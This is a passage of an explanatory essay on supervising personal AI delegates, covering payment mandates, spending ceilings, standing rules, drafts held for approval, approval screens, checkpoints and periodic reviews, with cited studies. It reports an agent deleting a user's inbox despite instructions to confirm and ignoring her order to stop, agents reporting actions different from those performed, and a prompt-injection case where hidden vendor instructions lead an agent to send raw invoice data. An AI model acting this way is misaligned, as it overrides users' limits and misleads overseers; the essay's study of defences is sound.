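For repeated purchases, the open Payment Mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The budget covers the new payment plus all earlier ones, so whoever checks it has to keep a running total.

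A user can later show what went wrong, because the open mandates record what the user agreed to and the closed mandates and receipts record what happened. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that even when the user consented in advance, fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators still need information on what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those limits.

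One weakness of AP2 is that it relies on the agent's own software to avoid using the same open mandate for two purchases. The specification forbids this reuse, but Credential Providers, payment networks and processors don't have to reject the second purchase, though they may.

Revocation is also less developed than expiry. The documentation recommends that the Shopping Agent let users manage their active mandates, but a user who no longer trusts the agent would want a way to cancel them without relying on it. The core specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task, and for now a short expiry is more dependable protection than revocation.

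Because the agent drafts the limits, a user who confirms mandates as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands could sign one that is far too broad, though they only have to approve once per task rather than for every action. So far AP2 is a design without published results on how people use it, and its sample programs run with simulated payment providers.

### Why a limit has to sit outside the model

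The simplest way to set a limit is to write it into the delegate's instructions, but the delegate may not follow it. Yan opens with an incident reported by Fast Company in 2026. Meta's AI safety director told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Both her limit and her attempt to revoke the mandate were messages to the model. Such messages influence what a language model does next, but nothing forces it to comply. If the mail program had refused to delete anything without her confirmation, no emails would have been lost even if the agent had ignored her instruction.

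Muruaga likewise argues that an approval rule written as an instruction, such as "always ask before deleting", is weaker than a separate program that intercepts each action and refuses those that lack approval. To test such a program, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had already fallen for the attack.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with hidden attacks, the share of attempts that leaked data fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. Once the program also checked each action against the task the user had declared, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that tried to destroy something, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that tried to manipulate something.

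With the protection in place, the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks dropped by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These results also come from Muruaga's tests of his own system. The program limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. It would have protected the inbox from deletion, but it couldn't have determined which messages the owner wanted to archive.

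#### Ceilings and alerts

A spending alert notifies the user that the delegate has passed some amount, but the delegate can keep spending. If the user is asleep, the spending continues until morning. A ceiling stops the spending even if nobody responds, and the next purchase either waits for the user or lapses.

Costs frustrate people who already use agents at home. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from January to April 2026 and used a language model to pick out first-person accounts. For each of the 73,093 posts in the final analysis, the model identified what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got what they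 wanted.

Writers got what they wanted in only 35.3% of posts about resource accounting, which covers how the agent tracks and limits what it uses up. This was the lowest share for any of the 18 parts of the agent. The share was 67.7% for posts about how well the agent did its task.

People often post because something has gone wrong, so these shares don't describe the average user. The model's labels agreed well with those of human coders overall, but less consistently on rarer categories. The researchers checked the labels on the same 400 posts they had used to refine the coding scheme. The counts don't measure how many of these complaints a ceiling would have prevented, but they suggest that a delegate's budget deserves as much care as its abilities.

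#### Amounts are easier to enforce than categories

A program can easily check whether $199 is less than $200, but a rule such as "never delete anything" is much harder to enforce because the program has to recognise which of the delegate's tools delete things. Yan built a program in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, then assigns the tool to categories such as deleting, sending or spending. The program then applies the user's rule for each category.

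Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 of them to improve the instructions and tested the result on the other 100. The model got the main category right for 90.0% of these tools, and its full set of categories matched the human labels for 69.0%. Searching for words such as "delete" did worse on all 120 tools, getting the main category right for 78.3% and the full set for 43.3%.

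Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category to see how these errors would affect users. The rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have let through. When the program asked the user about tools the model was unsure of, 11% of the tools that should have been stopped still got through without a question, and 7% of harmless tools triggered an unnecessary question. Most errors therefore came from labels the model was confident about.

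The model also changed its action labels for five of ten difficult tools when it classified each one ten times. The labels for ten clear tools never changed.

The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so error rates might be lower for a typical collection. But none of the tools had a misleading description designed to fool the model. Yan concludes that the classifier is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself. Someone setting up a delegate can avoid part of the problem by manually checking the labels for its most dangerous tools, or by not giving it those tools.

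### What happens when people write their own rules

Yan's main experiment tested what people do with standing rules. It used fixed labels that a researcher had checked, so classification errors could not affect the results. In August 2026, 113 US residents took part in three groups. The 34 people in one group approved or denied each of the 18 actions in a simulated day of errands. The seven overreach actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

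A second group had an automated reviewer. A language model had judged each action before the study began, and the reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote standing rules before the day started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

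| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per participant, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules reduced the number of questions but gave the weakest protection against overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having participants approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

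The rules did little because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. When the assistant did ask, participants mostly agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

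This group had the highest approval rate of the three for each of the seven actions, and it is unclear why. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer saw questions in it, and those who still did may have been more permissive to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it. Counting every participant and every automatic block, 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt they had done their checking, but the study didn't ask for their reasons.

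Chance differences between the groups are also an unlikely explanation. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was even larger, at 25.0 points, among the first 94 participants, who were randomly assigned. Only 16 of those 94 were rule-writers.

Before the task, Yan asked all participants how an assistant should handle various situations. "Ask" rules later sent 56 overreach actions to participants who had said the assistant should never take that kind of action, and they approved 24 of them. Participants still felt in control, and their ratings of control did not differ reliably from those in the other two groups.

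The categories were also too broad for some decisions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the $35 ride to the airport that the user had requested. Any price cap high enough for the ride would also have allowed the $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass. The rule needed a narrower scope, such as "the airport ride and nothing else", which is roughly what AP2's list of acceptable products provides.

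Besides breadth, another obstacle was that participants couldn't know in advance what would come up that day. Every private-data action in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never"; "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

Judging from the study's totals, people took an average of about 31 seconds to set the four rules. In a session of 18 actions, this used up most of the time saved by answering fewer questions, and the remaining saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving would grow over months of use. The experiment involved no real money and offered four coarse rules with no caps, budgets or expiry dates, so it did not test a full mandate like Ana's. Its results are still a good reason to distrust any mandate that consists mainly of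 "ask".

Yan suggests that the screen where people write their rules should show examples of what each choice would do, including how often "ask" would lead to a question. A designer could go further and require users to decide what the delegate should do in the most common cases. Ana would then decide whether the delegate may add insurance to a booking, and up to what price, instead of choosing a rule for "spending".

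### How rules widen over time

Users also create rules when they answer a question and tell the delegate not to ask again, as Claude Code lets them do for shell commands. Such a rule often covers more than the action the user was asked about. For example, if the command runs a script, the permission still applies after the script changes.

Yan cites a system called Janus, which turns a single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. In Yan's own experiment, 33 of the 35 rule-writers approved at least one overreach action. If each question had come with a "don't ask again" button, those 33 would have had a chance to approve an overreach permanently.

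A delegate that proposes rules based on past approvals has the same problem. A tired user who approves twenty restaurant bookings may not have meant to authorise the twenty-first. Yan still thinks such proposals are useful if they are narrow and the user confirms them. For example, after the user has approved several messages to one person, the delegate could suggest messaging that person without asking first, while still asking about new recipients.

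In AP2, the agent reduces what an open mandate still allows after each successful purchase, and often the mandate can't be used again. Similarly, a personal delegate could be allowed to tighten its own limits at any time, while only the user could loosen them, on a screen the delegate doesn't control. Rules created by a "don't ask again" button could be limited to the same recipient and a similar amount, and could expire after a month unless the user renews them.

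### What a mandate saves

In the invented example, the user's delegate takes 100 actions and makes 5 errors a month. Suppose the user spends €10 worth of time on a mandate that covers 80 of those actions and caps the loss from each covered error at €15. The delegate asks the user about the other 20.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the mandate | | €10 |
| Errors among the covered actions | 4 × €15 | €60 |
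| Questions about the other actions | 20 × €1 | €20 |
| Errors the user misses when asked | 1 × 40% × €40 | €16 |
| Total | | €106 |

This compares with €180 for always asking and €200 for never asking. Nearly all of the saving comes from the cap. If covered errors still cost €40 each, the total would be €206, slightly more than never asking. The mandate costs less than always asking as long as the cap keeps the loss per covered error below €33.50.

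The example probably overstates how much the cap saves, because it assumes that errors would cost the same for every action without the cap. In practice, users would probably apply the mandate first to their cheaper actions, where errors already cost less.

The result also depends on how many actions the mandate settles without a question to the user. Suppose the user chooses "ask" for four fifths of the covered actions, about the same share as in Yan's experiment. The delegate then decides 16 actions under the mandate and asks about 84, and the total rises to €173, only €7 less than asking about everything. If the user also approved two thirds of the errors when asked, as Yan's rule-writers did with overreach, the total would be about €218, more than if the delegate had never asked.

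## Holding drafts for approval

A standing mandate covers only the decisions Ana can make in advance. She can cap the price of a train ticket, but she can't write a rule for how to word an email requesting leave. The delegate can write that whole email and wait to send it until Ana has read it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Prepare.** The delegate does all the work that has no outside effect, such as writing the email or filling the cart.
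2. **Hold.** The mail program, shop or bank keeps the last step locked until Ana approves it.
3. **Show.** Ana sees exactly what will go out, together with what she needs to judge it.
4. **Decide.** She approves, edits or rejects the draft. If she does nothing, it waits, or lapses at a deadline.

Unlike an immediate question, a draft reaches Ana when the work is nearly done. She can read it when it suits her and correct it instead of just answering yes or no. Her corrections also show the delegate what she prefers. The drawbacks are that she throws away some of the delegate's work and that everything happens later than it otherwise would.

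Like a spending limit, the lock has to be enforced outside the model. For email, the delegate could have access to the drafts folder but not the send command. The lock must also cover changes made after approval. If the delegate can swap the attachment after Ana agrees, the email it sends may not be the one she approved. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that ties each approval to one tool, file and recipient, and their system checks again if any of these changes.

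### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What the user approves | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The exact words, recipients and attachments | Emails and invitations | The user has to read every one |
| Filled cart or form | The items, dates, total price and cancellation terms | Purchases, bookings and transfers | The price can change while the draft waits |
| Plan | The steps, before the delegate starts | Tasks with many steps or an unclear goal | Problems that come up later are not in it |
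| Checkpoint | The work so far | Long tasks where an early mistake spoils the rest | The user has to come back partway through |

A good draft for approval contains one decision that the user can judge as a whole. Booking a trip to Lisbon may take the delegate thirty clicks that mean little individually, but the user can judge a cart that shows the flight, the hotel and the total price. If the cart also holds theatre tickets, a restaurant deposit and a hire car, the user can easily overlook a wrong hotel date.

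### What the approval screen must show

Hossain and colleagues give an example of a request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with data the user didn't want sent.

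Their experiment with 80 volunteers, which tested a plain prompt against a fuller screen, also included two screens in between:

| Screen | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 45% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the next action | 57% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 s |
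| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 76% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts, rather than from how the facts were arranged. The last two screens, the log and the combined statement, contained the same information. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The combined statement may have helped people catch more, but 20 participants per screen were too few to tell. It did take them less time to read than the log.

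Participants also rated both fuller screens as much more demanding than the plain prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with them. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

Hossain and colleagues built their screen on four principles: repeat the user's own instruction word for word, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to its evidence. For Ana's €900 deposit, the screen could quote her instruction to pay the landlord named in the lease. It would then show the payee, account number and amount, followed by a sentence such as "This leaves €140 in your account, and you cannot reverse it." A link beside the account number would open the page of the lease it came from.

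These facts should come from records of what the delegate did, not from its own description. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it performed. In one case the agent reported choosing 4 July as a start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who approved the booking from the agent's list would have approved the wrong date.

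Software that assembles the facts can also miss something. In a separate test, the monitor behind the combined-effect screen flagged 107 of 120 violations. It reported a lack of evidence for six others and missed the remaining seven. The user would see those seven with no sign of a problem, on a screen that looks more trustworthy than a plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

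### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

The best-studied example of holding drafts for approval is replies to patients. In many hospitals, when a patient writes to a doctor through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply. The doctor can edit the draft or write a new reply, and nothing goes out until the doctor sends it.

#### Catching errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors: a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

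Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the errors and only one corrected all four. Only five physicians flagged the child's condition.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least four others per draft edited the text but left the error in. A delegate therefore can't take an edit as proof that the user has checked the rest of the draft.

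These practising doctors were reviewing material in their own field, but they caught only about a third of the errors, and 90% said they trusted the drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. The exercise was small, and the physicians may be more careful with their own patients than with fictitious ones. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, a much higher rate than in the invented example of 100 actions, and rarer errors are usually harder to notice.

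#### Saving time

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Mandal and colleagues, analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system over ten months. When the professionals saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. The system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

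Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 24 fewer than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff used only about one draft in five, so spending six seconds on each of the other four would cancel the saving. Mandal and colleagues recommend drafting replies only to messages where a draft is likely to help.

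Clinicians in a Dutch hospital used the drafts more often but didn't save time either. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians who had completed a short course on the tool. They started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%, though some may have opened it by accident. They kept more than about a tenth of the draft in only 227 of those, a quarter of all replies.

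| How the clinician replied | Time before starting | Writing time | Total time | Length of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 words |
| From a draft, keeping more than a tenth | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 words |
| From a draft, keeping less | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 words |

The figures are medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total. Useful drafts shortened the writing by 14 seconds, but clinicians spent 19 seconds longer before they began writing. The difference in total time was too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each row may have differed in difficulty. Replies based on useful drafts were longer, which may suit a worried patient but not one who wants a quick answer.

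Drafts can make work feel lighter even when they don't save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, 162 staff used a fifth of the drafts and saved no measurable time, but their scores for workload and exhaustion fell. In another, staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

#### Missing questions

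In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) examined what clinicians would have to change in a model's drafts. They collected 146,000 conversations from a hospital in the United States, used 144,000 as training data and drew their test cases from the rest. For each test message, they compared the model's draft with a clinician's reply, measuring recall (the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains) and precision (the share of the draft that the clinician could keep).

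On 300 real patient messages, drafts from three small models averaged 26% recall and 7% precision. The clinicians would have had to add most of their reply and delete nearly all of the draft. Training the models on earlier conversations raised precision to 15% but lowered recall to 16%, which would have left the clinicians less to delete but more to add.

The measure is strict, because a doctor may be willing to send a reply she wouldn't have written. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared only the themes of the replies, such as reassurance or a plan for further tests, the untrained models scored 58% on a combined measure of precision and recall. The three models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody timed any actual editing.

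The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, which assessed drafts from a different system, reviewers found fault with the information gathering in 52 of 139 replies to general messages. That system had access to the patients' medications but not the doctors' notes.

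A personal delegate can make the same mistake when it lacks a fact or a preference. If it doesn't know which week Ana wants off, it might write an email asking for the first week of June, and fluent writing would make the guess harder to spot. It should leave the dates blank and mark the gap, so that she can't approve the email without filling it in.

#### From the clinic to the errand

The low catch rate probably applies to Ana too, since she will also be reading finished, plausible text that is usually right. Unwanted drafts will probably add to her work as well. If her delegate drafts a reply to every email, she has two messages to read instead of one.

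The time figures apply less well to Ana's train booking, because a good cart saves her much more time than a good paragraph saves a doctor. A doctor who rejects a draft writes perhaps 34 words instead, while Ana would have to compare trains, find the cheapest fare and enter her details again. A cart is also easier to check, because she only has to look at a date, a price and a name.

Ana knows her own wishes better than a doctor can know a patient's body, so she will see at once that an email to her sister sounds wrong. But she can't tell whether an account number is right without comparing it with the lease. The screen should therefore draw her attention to facts she would otherwise have no reason to question.

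The hospital drafts in most of these studies came from models released in 2023 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. More suitable models already seem to help. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and expected to make fewer edits to those from the hospital's own models than to those from the medical record vendor's, though some of the medical recommendations still worried them. Better drafts contain fewer errors, but they may also make the user less likely to catch the ones that remain.

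### Approving a plan

Ana can approve a plan before the delegate starts, rather than check its finished work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people look at plans more critically. That may be right, but the gap could have other explanations.

A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a user to reject it. Suppose that users reject each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance that they reject at least one of 16 steps is

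1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Users may therefore be no more critical of each step in a plan than of each prompt. The exact match is a coincidence, because real steps aren't independent and plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that little extra scrutiny is needed to explain the gap.

Plans are also more likely to contain mistakes, because the agent has just interpreted the request for the first time, while later prompts often concern routine commands within an approach the user has already accepted. Users can also turn down a plan without losing any work. A "rejection" may only mean that the user asked for a small change; Anthropic doesn't define the term, and it doesn't give the number of plans. People who ask for plans may have harder tasks or be more careful to begin with.

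A fair test would plant the same error in a plan and in a prompt and count how many people catch it in each. Anthropic did this with prompts alone. Until someone runs the full comparison, we can't draw a firm conclusion from the 39% about the catch rate for plans.

Even if users are no more attentive to plans, approving a plan takes one decision instead of 16. It also lets Ana correct a misunderstanding before the delegate has spent an hour on it. But she approves only what the delegate expects to do. She can't tell from a plan to "book a hotel near the conference for under €150" that the only room left is non-refundable, so she still needs to see the filled cart before the delegate pays.

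### Placing checkpoints in a long task

A delegate can stop at checkpoints between the plan and the finished work. Checking every step is tedious, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Zhou and colleagues worked out where to place the checks by studying how people deal with an agent's mistakes.

Their eight initial participants each supervised five tasks, including planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Most followed the same pattern. They checked whether the final result looked right, and if it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the problem. They then corrected the first wrong step, and the agent redid the rest. Participants checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and made a correction in 33.

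#### The model

The model minimises the time that checks and repairs are expected to take. Suppose that the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and the symbols mean:

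- C(j): the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j.
- D(m): the time to inspect the steps after i, one by one, until the user finds the error at m.
- K(m): the time to tell the agent what to change.
- R(m, j): the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- V(j): the expected time from step j onward if the agent makes its next check at the best point. V is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

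If every step since i was correct, the user only does the check and moves on. If the first error is at m, the user also goes through the diagnosis, the correction and the repeated steps, then continues from m − 1, the last step known to be correct. The probabilities follow from the agent's success rate at each step. For example, if steps i + 1 to j each have a 90% chance of success, the chance of no error is 0.9^(j − i). The program starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the j that minimizes T(i, j) for each i.

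An invented two-step task shows what the answer depends on. The delegate picks a hotel and then fills in the booking form, and it gets each step right 80% of the time. Confirming takes the user 10 seconds, and inspecting a step takes 5. The example leaves out K because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the checks happen.

| Time to redo one step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
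|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 63.5 s | 57.5 s |
| 10 s | 26.0 s | 32.5 s |

The extra check saves 6 seconds on average when redoing a step takes a minute, but wastes 6.5 seconds when redoing it takes 10. Frequent checks save time if the delegate is slow or often wrong, while a fast, reliable delegate can work longer without them.

#### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants, recruited from a university community, used both arrangements for three kinds of task. The agent was simulated, with fixed speeds and planted errors, and the model used success rates from earlier runs of real agents.

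| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Chance of a run without errors | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17.4% |
| Editing images | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Playing Overcooked, a cooking video game | 16 | 93% | 31% | 15.6% |

On average, checkpoints cut the time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted their work.

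Nearly all the benefit came when errors occurred early. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the main comparison contained an error, but by the model's own success rates, about a third of runs would contain none. In those runs, the extra checks only take time. The experiment also had no third group with evenly spaced checks or one early check, so it supports checking before the end but doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the formula.

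The participants sat through the agent's working time, which made up 78% of the total, whereas Ana would do something else while her personal delegate worked. Redoing a step would then take little of her time, but a checkpoint she doesn't see for three hours would delay the task by three hours. The best schedule for her would therefore have fewer stops than the model's schedule for someone who is watching.

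The model also assumes that the user notices every error at a checkpoint and that each result is clearly right or wrong. In the initial study, people missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which some users would have preferred. If a user carelessly approved a result, the model would treat all the earlier steps as correct and never send the user back to them.

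Finally, the model accounts for time but not harm, so it wouldn't make the delegate stop before a non-refundable payment if the payment was quick and usually right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. For Ana's trip, two stops would provide most of the protection. The delegate would stop once after choosing the dates and the hotel, since a mistake there spoils every later step, and again before paying.

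### What drafts cost

Suppose the delegate in the invented example holds all 100 of its monthly actions as drafts, and reading each one takes €0.50 of the user's attention. That is half as much as an immediate question, because the user can choose when to read. Reading the drafts costs €50 a month, and each error the user misses adds €40.

| Catch rate | Immediate question each time | Draft each time | Never asking |
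|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | €273 | €223 | €200 |
| 30% | €240 | €190 | €200 |
| 60% | €180 | €130 | €200 |

Holding drafts for approval is better than never asking if the user catches more than 25% of the errors, while the threshold for immediate questions is 50%. The physicians caught about a third, just above the threshold for drafts.

The €0.50 is an assumption, and the Dutch clinicians' extra reading time is a reason to doubt it. If reviewing a draft takes as much attention as answering a question, the draft is no cheaper. Even then, the user can repair a faulty draft and still get the task done, while a plain "no" leaves it undone.

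The totals also leave out the cost of waiting. At a 60% catch rate, drafts save €70 compared with never asking, so they remain worthwhile if delay costs less than €0.70 per action on average. At 30%, the limit is €0.10, and a single missed fare could use up the month's saving.

The delegate can improve these figures by holding fewer drafts. With a 5% chance of error and a 30% catch rate, reading a draft is worth €0.50 only if a mistake would cost more than about €33. A mistake with Ana's deposit or her email to her employer would cost more than that, but one with a €10 taxi would not.

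## Saving questions for periodic reviews

The streaming subscription that Ana rarely uses renews in 12 days. Her delegate has nothing to draft until it knows whether she still wants the service, and no reason to interrupt her today. It can save the question for a periodic review, so that it interrupts her once for many questions instead of once for each. But every saved question has to wait, and the delegate needs to know what it may do in the meantime.

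### How the queue works

1. The delegate records the question, the task it belongs to, the possible answers, any deadline, and what will happen if Ana doesn't reply.
2. It continues with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.
3. It keeps looking for the answer in material it is allowed to read, such as her emails and past orders.
4. If it finds the answer, it withdraws the question.
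5. At the review, Ana answers whatever is left, and the delegate resumes each task.

Some agent software already supports parts of this. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, an agent can retrieve past records while a confirmation request is open, but actions that need consent must wait for approval. Work in progress is lost if the program crashes, so a delegate that saves questions for days has to store them somewhere more permanent.

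The voice assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) keeps a record of each background task, including its progress and any open requests. Where the background software allows it, each request stays linked to its task, so a later answer reaches the right task. Ana needs this link if she replies "the second one" to a question from last Tuesday.

The delegate can safely withdraw a question about a fact once it has found the fact in a reliable source, such as Ana's lease. A preference is harder to find in old records, because the fact that Ana paid for a subscription for three years doesn't show that she wants a fourth. The delegate can withdraw a request for permission only if she has already given that permission, for instance in a standing mandate.

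### Which questions can wait

Saving a question does harm mainly when the delegate carries on under a wrong assumption instead of stopping where it needs the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly that harm builds up by removing a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplying it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the full task normally took.

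The clearest results came from short tasks in which agents used ordinary software tools. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent didn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which data to use.

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
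| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents can discover some of it by exploring.

Other tasks showed weaker effects. In software repair, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the actions still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. In simulated office work, agents failed so often that the timing of goal questions made no clear difference. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures support this only for some tasks. The goal column is also based on only 18 combinations of task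 and model, and the input column on only 28.

Whether a question can wait for the review depends more on how much work needs the answer than on how long the question has been open. If Ana asks a delegate to "sort something out" for her sister's birthday, it can't do much until it knows whether she means a dinner or a present, so it should ask before starting or leave the whole task until the review. A question about the wording on the card can wait for days because only the last step depends on it.

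Models may not time their questions well on their own. In 300 sessions where they were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the task. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but whoever sets up a delegate can have it list its open questions before it begins a task, instead of relying on it to judge when to ask.

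### How often to hold a review

Reviewing more often takes more of the user's time but shortens the wait for answers. Let F be the burden of putting other work aside and remembering what the delegate was doing, which each review imposes on top of answering the questions. Let λ be the number of questions that arise per day, w the burden of keeping one question waiting for a day, and T the number of days between reviews.

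Reviews cost F/T per day. A question that comes up at a random moment waits T/2 days on average, so waiting costs λwT/2 per day. Together they cost

F/T + λwT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2F/(λw))

Shops use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

In the invented example, the delegate has 100 questions a month, or λ = 3.33 a day. If F is €2 and w is €0.05, the best interval is √24, or about 4.9, days.

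| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews per month | Cost of waiting per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60.00 | €2.50 | €62.50 |
| 2 | €30.00 | €5.00 | €35.00 |
| 5 | €12.00 | €12.50 | €24.50 |
| 7 | €8.57 | €17.50 | €26.07 |
| 10 | €6.00 | €25.00 | €31.00 |

The value of w is only an estimate, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of errors. If the true cost of waiting is four times the estimate, the best interval is only half as long, and keeping the longer one raises the total cost by 25%. Ana might as well choose a weekly review, which costs €1.57 a month more than a five-day one but is much easier to remember. She can also lower F by attaching the review to something she already does, such as planning her week.

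#### Deadlines

The formula assumes that each extra day of waiting adds the same loss. But with a deadline, waiting causes no loss until the deadline passes, and then the whole loss occurs at once.

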